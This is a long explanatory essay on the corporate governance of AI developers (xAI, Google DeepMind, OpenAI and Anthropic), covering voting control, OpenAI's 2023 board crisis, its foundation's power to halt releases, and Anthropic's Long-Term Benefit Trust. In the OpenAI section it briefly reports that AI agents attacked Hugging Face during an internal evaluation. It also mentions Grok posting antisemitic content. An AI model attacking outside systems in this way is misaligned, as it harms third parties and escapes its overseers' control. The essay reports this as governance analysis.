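Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. Its registered purpose was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit roots.

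The change attracted so little notice that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in a comparison it compiled about a year later. Shareholders of a benefit corporation can vote to end that status without the consent of the people it was meant to benefit. The status is therefore weakest in a company with a controlling founder, who may hold most of the votes needed to end it.

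Two mergers then took xAI further from its original form. It acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX accounted for both as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the companies on each side. The AI developer is now a division of an ordinary for-profit corporation. SpaceX warned investors that it had not finished giving the division the management structure, controls and procedures that a company of its size needs.

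### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a dual-class share structure, and at the start of 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of its votes. Hassabis runs the lab, now called Google DeepMind, but he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and doesn't have the voting control that Page and Brin have.

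When Google bought DeepMind, the lab's founders tried to protect it from its new owner by obtaining a promise of an ethics board. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, a signed agreement would give that board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google has never published the agreement or the board's membership.

They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that one idea was a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks had ended without Google's agreement. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

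DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. They had sold their shares and had no votes. The lab lost about £477 million in 2019, the year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. If it had become independent, someone else would have had to pay for its staff and computing power. Google had less and less reason to give up research that its products might need. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have left behind most of what they wanted to control. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, which tied the lab more closely to Google's products.

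Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had two main internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the lab's chief operating officer and a vice president, checks research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Under the 2025 version of the lab's safety framework, these councils or a compliance council at Google review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

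A team that needs that approval cannot simply ignore an objection, so in practice the councils can delay or block teams below them. But executives who answer to Hassabis and Pichai chair the councils. No council has a published power to halt a release without the consent of senior executives, and the framework has no rule for settling a disagreement if the chief executive insists on releasing.

*Time* reported in 2024 that when DeepMind joined Google, its leaders also secured a promise that the military would not use the lab's technology. That condition lasted about a decade. In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles to remove the pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind on the merits, but even if he had still objected, he would have had no vote to stop the change.

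### Would a founder use this power for caution?

If a chief executive delays a profitable model, shareholders may be disappointed, and in an ordinary company they can replace the board. A founder with voting control doesn't face that risk. Meta's directors make a general version of this argument when they defend the company's dual-class structure as a way to focus on the long term. Independent boards also have a mixed record. Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper (in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*).

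Whitehead nevertheless rejects relying on one person's judgement as the final safeguard. If a founder misjudges a risk, the directors are poorly placed to correct it because they depend on the founder for their seats, and the other shareholders can't outvote the founder. Trust in a particular founder also doesn't justify giving the same control to the founder's heirs. Musk's heirs could inherit his shares and keep the ten votes that each one carries.

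Voting control protects a founder only from being outvoted by other shareholders. It does not slow down rivals or make the founder indifferent to money. For every dollar that caution takes off SpaceX's value, Musk loses about 46 cents if all his shares vest, while Zuckerberg loses between 13 and 14 cents for every dollar taken off Meta's. Whether either man would accept such a loss depends on his priorities, which cannot be inferred from the share structure.

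Both have accepted losses. In 2025 Meta spent about $21 billion, 18% of its costs, on Reality Labs, its unprofitable virtual-reality division. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, while its AI division spent heavily on computing power. Ordinary shareholders might have stopped some of this spending. But the founders accepted these losses to build new things faster, which is weak evidence that they would accept losses to build something more slowly.

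Meta's delay of a Muse model is better evidence for founder control. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had held the model back because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company he controls can evidently put off a launch. However, this is his own account, and he gave it while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, an argument that an example of voluntary restraint supports. It is also unclear from his account who proposed the delay and whether he resisted it. The delay would be stronger evidence if Meta showed what it had lost by waiting, or if a safety team had forced a reluctant Zuckerberg to accept it.

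xAI's record points the other way. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day, and did not publish a safety report on it until August. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI asked for a postponement and that Musk refused. Still, a serious public failure did not delay the launch by even a day, and the company's owners had no independent means of insisting on one.

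Google was slower than OpenAI to offer the public a chatbot, although its researchers had built one before ChatGPT appeared. Executives had held it back partly over concerns about safety and the company's reputation. *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that, after ChatGPT's success, Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for advice and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Competition is a much more likely explanation for the change than the founders' control as shareholders, because their voting power had not changed.

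These cases support the claim that a founder with voting control can make the company wait, and that colleagues who want to wait when the founder doesn't have to rely on persuasion. They don't support a general claim that such founders are more or less careful than other chief executives. A leader without special shares can also be hard to remove, as OpenAI's board found with Sam Altman in 2023.

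## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit foundation

The directors who dismissed Altman had more formal power over their company than most boards have. No shareholder could vote them out, and they owed no duty to the investors who funded OpenAI's models. Altman still returned within days, and OpenAI has since rebuilt its legal structure around a nonprofit with narrower powers.

### The design of 2015 to 2019

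OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It had no owners. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their fiduciary duties to the mission. Members of the public cannot sue a careless director, so Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

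Donations could not pay for ever larger models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors got a claim on profits but no vote on directors, and OpenAI advised them in their contracts to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

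OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI never published in full. A cap of 100 times has no effect until a company is enormously profitable, and until then investors had the usual reasons to want growth. The nonprofit also had a reason to want growth, because it would receive any returns above the caps.

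The nonprofit was to keep any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI, so the board was free not to sell it.

### The dismissal, day by day

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Toner, a policy researcher; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the outside members together made a majority.

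On Thursday 16 November, the four told Murati that she would become interim chief executive, and Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call on Friday.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a call that he was fired. Brockman learned minutes later that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever defended the decision as the board's duty to the mission but did not tell employees what Altman had done. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

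**Saturday 18 November.** Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. The discussions did not lead to a merger.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices on a guest badge to negotiate. Murati wanted him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

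On **Monday 20 November**, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. By evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-member board. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

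Employees had a good deal of money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares (strictly, units that entitled them to part of the profits) at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Press reports put the planned sale at around $1 billion, an average of about $1.3 million per employee, although holdings were far from equal. The buyers were unlikely to pay that price for a company whose staff were leaving. The planned sale doesn't show that people signed for the money, because they had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman or resented a decision that nobody would explain, and once most colleagues had signed, refusing took more courage than signing.

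### What the board could not do

The directors could have kept Altman out indefinitely, and no court, regulator or investor overruled them. But they could not make anyone work for his replacement, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, had offered jobs to everyone who left.

That offer meant that holding out would serve no safety purpose. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. They had a case under charity law, since their duty was to humanity and not to the business. But the same researchers would have continued similar work at an ordinary for-profit company, where the nonprofit had no authority.

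The board caused some of its own weakness. It had Sutskever's memo about Altman and published none of it. It had not prepared Microsoft for the decision, and it named an interim chief executive without making sure she supported it. A board with better evidence and a willing successor might have kept more of the staff, so the episode doesn't prove that a nonprofit board can't remove a popular chief executive.

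The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

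The summary should be read with some caution because OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the precise dynamics as still contested. If WilmerHale was right about the motive, the old board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, but its complaint still bears on safety because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is dangerous.

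### From the first plan to the settlement

The new board inherited the old structure, which investors increasingly wanted OpenAI to abandon. In December 2024 the company proposed letting a public benefit corporation "run and control" the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

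Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and her office later hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had jurisdiction because the charity operated and held assets in his state. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The claim is self-serving but plausible, since it is hard to see why else OpenAI would have given up the simpler plan. OpenAI later said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

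The company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Investors' capped claims became ordinary stock with no cap. The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

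The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that mark. At the end of 2025, the foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares about $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

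Although the foundation has only a 26% stake, it controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that the state and OpenAI concluded the day before the restructuring, sets out this power and the main limits on it. Any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of the company and any issue of new shares that carry votes for directors needs the foundation's approval. The foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares.

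The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but doesn't describe its power to remove them that way. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. (Not For Private Gain is a group of campaigners, several of them lawyers, who opposed the conversion.) If each common share carries one vote and the threshold counts all shares, the other holders, who had 74% of the shares in October 2025, would have needed about nine tenths of their own votes to remove a director against the foundation's wishes, and Microsoft alone could have blocked them. The foundation would also choose the replacements. The shareholders' power is therefore weak for now, but it grows a little whenever OpenAI sells new stock and dilutes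 the foundation.

### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they balance profit and public benefit. A director who votes to release a risky model because a delay would cost billions breaches the safety rule, though the ordinary balancing test might well excuse the vote.

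The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive.

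This is the authority to stop releases. It is less clear whether the committee can also stop work earlier in development. It reviews safety practices during development, and a broad approval right could let it stop a training run, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. The details are in a board resolution of September 2024 and in the contract, neither of which OpenAI has published. Authority over earlier work matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, when no release was in question. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

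The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His sworn testimony is better evidence than a clause in a contract, but he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A company can agree to a short delay without giving up much, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if the committee tried to block an important product for months.

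The attorneys general can enforce these terms. Disputes under California's agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. An official who objected could use that time to prepare a challenge, with the foundation paying for any experts.

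### Counting the directors

At the restructuring, the foundation had eight directors: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which had no other members. In July 2026 the foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only.

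If nobody has left in the meantime, the foundation now has eleven directors and the company has nine, all of whom also sit on the foundation's board. Only Kolter and Christiano serve the foundation alone. Removing a company director would take six votes if all eleven foundation directors voted, so the two would need the support of at least four colleagues who also sit on the company's board.

Christiano is an unusual choice for a board that critics accuse of being too loyal to the company. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from the center's work on OpenAI matters and from all its model evaluations.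 He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was still a member when Kolter joined in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement of the appointment. Altman left within weeks, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If those four still serve, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board.

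Christiano was appointed about a month before the end of the year Delaware had allowed for at least two foundation directors to be off the company's board, and he plainly qualifies. California's wording is that at least one "current" foundation director besides Kolter will serve only the foundation. "Current" could refer to anyone in office when the year ended, which would include Christiano, or to someone already in office when the parties signed. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the foundation alone, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the company's board. Nobody is known to have done so. The appointment gave the foundation an independent director but left the number of shared directors at nine.

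### Do shared directors defeat the purpose?

The power to appoint and remove directors works as a check when the people who hold it are not the ones it can remove. At OpenAI, nine foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power over the company's board becomes "effectively meaningless". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, fears that profits could sway directors without their intending it. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

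Outside interests may add to the problem. Vélez and Vince run businesses that are OpenAI customers and are profiled on its website. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

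Not For Private Gain also found no public sign, as of September 2026, that the foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The foundation had hired staff to give away money but had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors can still order a halt, but it is much less likely to discover that one is needed unless the company's employees report the problem.

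OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, since a foundation board that learned about the company only through formal reports would know very little. But Kolter's position weakens the argument, because he gets the same information as the company's directors without being one of them, and the foundation could give observer seats to most of its other directors too.

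The overlap between the boards does less harm on safety questions than critics sometimes imply. The company's directors must put the mission first on those questions, so someone who sits on both boards has the same legal duty in either seat. The conflict remains on everything else, including lobbying, how fast to raise money and, perhaps, how much computing power to give safety research. OpenAI has not disclosed how it defines "safety and security", and under a narrow definition directors would balance profit and mission as usual in most early decisions.

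Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mostly to hand out grants. Even Not For Private Gain calls it a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024. The group's comparison also includes the structure that both replaced:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full, including management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
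| Mission before profit | On all matters | No; directors would at best balance the two | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, from press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Attorneys general | Oversee the nonprofit and, through it, the company | Little say over the company | Oversee the foundation's powers and 20 agreed terms |

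The reply is correct, but it compares the settlement with a plan that would have removed nearly all of the nonprofit's control. Compared with the structure it replaced, the settlement left the nonprofit with much more money but without its control of management or its claim to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant, which rewards very fast growth, could bias the foundation's judgement about when to release a model. The old right to profits above the caps created a similar temptation, so the warrant changes the foundation's incentives less than it appears to.

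The events of 2023 also weaken the case for going back to the earlier structure. The directors who dismissed Altman had full control of management, and three of the four had no job at the company, yet they could not make their decision last. The Safety and Security Committee's power is smaller but easier to use, because delaying one model does not force 700 people to choose between their employer and its chief executive, and the committee can cite a contract backed by officials of two states. If a future foundation board wanted to dismiss Altman again, it would need the votes of people who sit with him on the company's board, and it would face employees whose shares are worth far more than in 2023.

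### The registration statement

Outsiders could check several of these points in OpenAI's registration statement, the filing that contains its prospectus. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted the statement confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* quotes the company as saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." A confidential submission lets the regulator comment before investors see the filing.

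OpenAI's registration statement had not become public by late 2026. US rules require a company to publish this document at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Financial Express' *OpenAI hires Pragya Misra to lead India, South Asia business development* reports that OpenAI postponed the listing, that Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised", and that Brockman said in November that the company would probably be ready in 2027.

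The published version would normally include the charter, the bylaws and important contracts. It should show how Class N shares would work in a listed company, and it might include the committee's contract with its definition of safety and security. A listed OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, because the foundation alone appoints the directors. Unlike SpaceX, it could not use that status to avoid having a majority of independent directors, because it has promised California to have one.

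## Anthropic: control by a trust and by the founders

At OpenAI, most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are the directors themselves. Anthropic gave that role to outsiders, the trustees of its mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They elect a majority of the board and own no stock in the company. The founders separately hold a guaranteed majority in most shareholder votes.

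### The trust as first designed

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company created the trust two years later. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why its leaders thought the public benefit corporation form was not enough. That form does not make directors answerable to the public, because shareholders elect them. The trust was an attempt to give some of the votes for directors to people with no money at stake.

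The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. Under the design described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money. The charter also gave the trustees advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. This gives them time to object or start replacing directors, but doesn't let them veto the action.

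On the original schedule, the trust could have chosen a majority of the board by November 2024, but it took longer. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. The board then seems to have had five members, of whom the trust had chosen two, Hastings and the software executive Jay Kreps.

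By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three directors in those seats: Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth was empty. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other three seats. The charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a three-to-three tie. Because one of the trust's seats was vacant six weeks before the listing, its directors could not have outvoted him and the two directors whom shareholders had elected.

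### Five classes of stock

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, lists five classes of stock. Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026) names some of the holders, based on the final version of the prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders' personal holdings | One per share | Yes |
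| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google; also the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
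| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of its computing power, and both own its stock. Their Class N shares carry no vote, so they can put pressure on the company through their contracts but not at a shareholder meeting. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. The Public Benefit Fund holds 6.5% of all the stock, also without a vote.

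Class E is the strangest of the five. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing closely in his newsletter, thezvi. An employee who plans to keep all of their stock therefore gets few of these votes, and most go to people who have promised to give away some of their wealth.

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains. Meta and SpaceX are also controlled companies, but the person who controls each one also owns a large part of it. The trust, by contrast, would not gain or lose from changes in Anthropic's share price.

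### A vote of public shareholders against the founders

The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. The charter sets its weight for each vote so that it always comes to 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry A votes, the founders' share must carry F votes such that F / (F + A) = 0.501, which gives:

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 billion Class A shares can vote and that public shareholders nominate their own candidate for one of the three seats the trust does not fill. The Class F share would then carry about 10.04 billion votes, so the founders' candidate would win by about 40 million votes even if every Class A share backed the rival.

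In practice the margin would be much wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. Figures from the amended prospectus, reported in Financial Express, add up to about 1.7 billion of these shares for the seven founders, including some stock options. With those shares included, the founders' side would have 11.74 billion votes to 8.3 billion, or nearly 59%. The 980 million shares sold in the offering would carry less than 5% of the vote.

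If Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares to pay for computing power, the single Class F share's votes would rise to about 12.05 billion, and the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote. Their voting power does not depend on how much stock they own, so on the published terms they could sell most of it and keep their majority. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, by contrast, would weaken if he sold enough stock or the company issued enough to others.

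The prospectus says that buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The word "generally" matters because the founders can disagree. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority directs the whole Class F share, so four founders can control it. Those four would together own roughly 5% to 7% of the company, depending on which shares are counted. Dario Amodei would need three of the other founders to form a majority.

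If the founders reach no majority, perhaps because one abstains and the other six split evenly, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, provided enough shareholders take part. Libnanews' *Anthropic* takes this rule from the final prospectus. If Class A shareholders then voted 60 to 40 against management, the founders' votes would split the same way, and the public shareholders would win. This cannot happen at SpaceX, where Elon Musk does not share control.

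### A vote of the trust against management

The founders' 50.1% does not count when the trust elects its own directors. If the trustees concluded that the board had let management take an unacceptable risk with a new model, they could not dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The cover page of the registration statement gives the trust only the power to elect and remove directors, so it would have to work through them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further than the registration statement and says the trust can stop company decisions.

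If the trustees were free to act as they chose, they could remove all four of their directors and elect four who shared their view, without shareholder approval. The new directors could then outvote the other three to replace the chief executive or halt a training run.

The trust may not be able to fill all four seats on its own, however. Mowshowitz calls one of them "trickier" than the rest, because the trust reportedly needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill it. If the committee refuses, the board would have three new directors and three old ones, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail if they split evenly. If the charter adopted for the listing kept the old tie-break rule, Dario Amodei would decide every tied vote. Without that rule, the trust's three directors could block anything that needs the board's approval, but they could not order a change.

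Much would then depend on the nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, Daniela Amodei is a member. She may not be able to refuse a candidate on her own, since directors chosen by the trust can also serve on the committee. But if the trustees dismissed all four of their directors at once, they could remove everyone on the committee likely to help them. Replacing three and keeping the fourth would be safer, though the outcome would then depend on whether that director was willing to vote against management.

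### Who can override the trust

Under the original rules, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, mainly criticised this power, since Anthropic had not published the details. Critics worried especially that Amazon and Google might gather enough votes.

The charter itself seemed to give shareholders no way to override the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, concluded that the Class T stock would last forever unless the trust agreed to give it up. Reading a later version, loops also found that converting the Class T share required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not made public.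 For three years, outsiders couldn't tell how many shareholders it would take to abolish the trust.

The listing brought a clearer rule for dissolving the trust. All seven founders must approve, and so must a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amazon and Google cannot start the process, and their Class N stock would normally give them no vote in it. This mostly removes the old worry about big investors, but it gives the founders control over whether the trust can be dissolved.

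The founders can end the trust only if they all agree, although four of them are enough to decide an ordinary shareholder vote. The need for unanimity is a real obstacle, because in a serious dispute about safety a single founder could save the trust by siding with the trustees.

The second condition, a shareholder majority, may be easier to meet. If the Class F share counts towards it, seven founders who agree already have 50.1% and need no other votes. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, which suggests that the Class E votes count here and that the Class F share is not enough alone. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also told NPR that, in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could join forces and "neutralize" the trustees' rights. On this reading, they would not need the agreement of anyone outside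 the company.

How employees would vote is hard to guess. Those with the most Class E votes have pledged the most to charity, and many joined because of Anthropic's mission, so they might defend a trust that was slowing down a dangerous model. But they also know the founders and may never have met a trustee, so they might side with the founders instead. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 700 employees backed a chief executive they knew against directors who would not explain themselves. Trustees who wanted the staff's support would need to make their case openly and early.

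The trustees could probably change directors within days, while a listed company usually needs weeks to hold a shareholder vote. The new board could then halt a model or replace the chief executive before the founders managed to dissolve the trust. But the trustees, and anyone they asked to take over as chief executive, would expect the founders to dissolve the trust afterwards.

### When most founders have left

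Founder LLC keeps its 50.1% while at least three founders remain eligible, so if only three remain, two of them could direct it. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews. The founders' special vote can therefore continue for about a year and a half after departures leave fewer than three.

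Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees would lose their Class E votes at the same time. The trust would keep its four seats, and the founders and staff would no longer have the votes to combine against it. The board would also become staggered, as KSL describes, so only some directors would face election in any year. An investor trying to change the board would need to win more than one annual election, and would still control only the minority of seats open to shareholders.

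This arrangement is much closer to what people usually imagine when they hear that a trust controls Anthropic, but it may be a long way off. Five of the seven founders must leave first, which Vonk guesses could take five years or thirty. All seven have stayed since 2021. Mowshowitz expects the change to come well after the time when Anthropic itself expects AI systems that transform the world. If he is right, the founders will still hold their special vote when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

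### Who the trustees are and what they know

Anthropic's leaders chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the first selection may have helped find people who believe in the mission, or may make the trustees less independent than they look. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

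None of those five left because of a dispute with the company. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post in AI safety, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. For a while after Christiano's departure, the trust had only three members.

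The trust has since recruited prominent people from other fields. In July 2026 it appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine in October. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair when applied to these trustees. The registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, and Christiano was the best-known safety researcher the trust has had. But a former central banker has more experience than most engineers of making unpopular decisions under political pressure.

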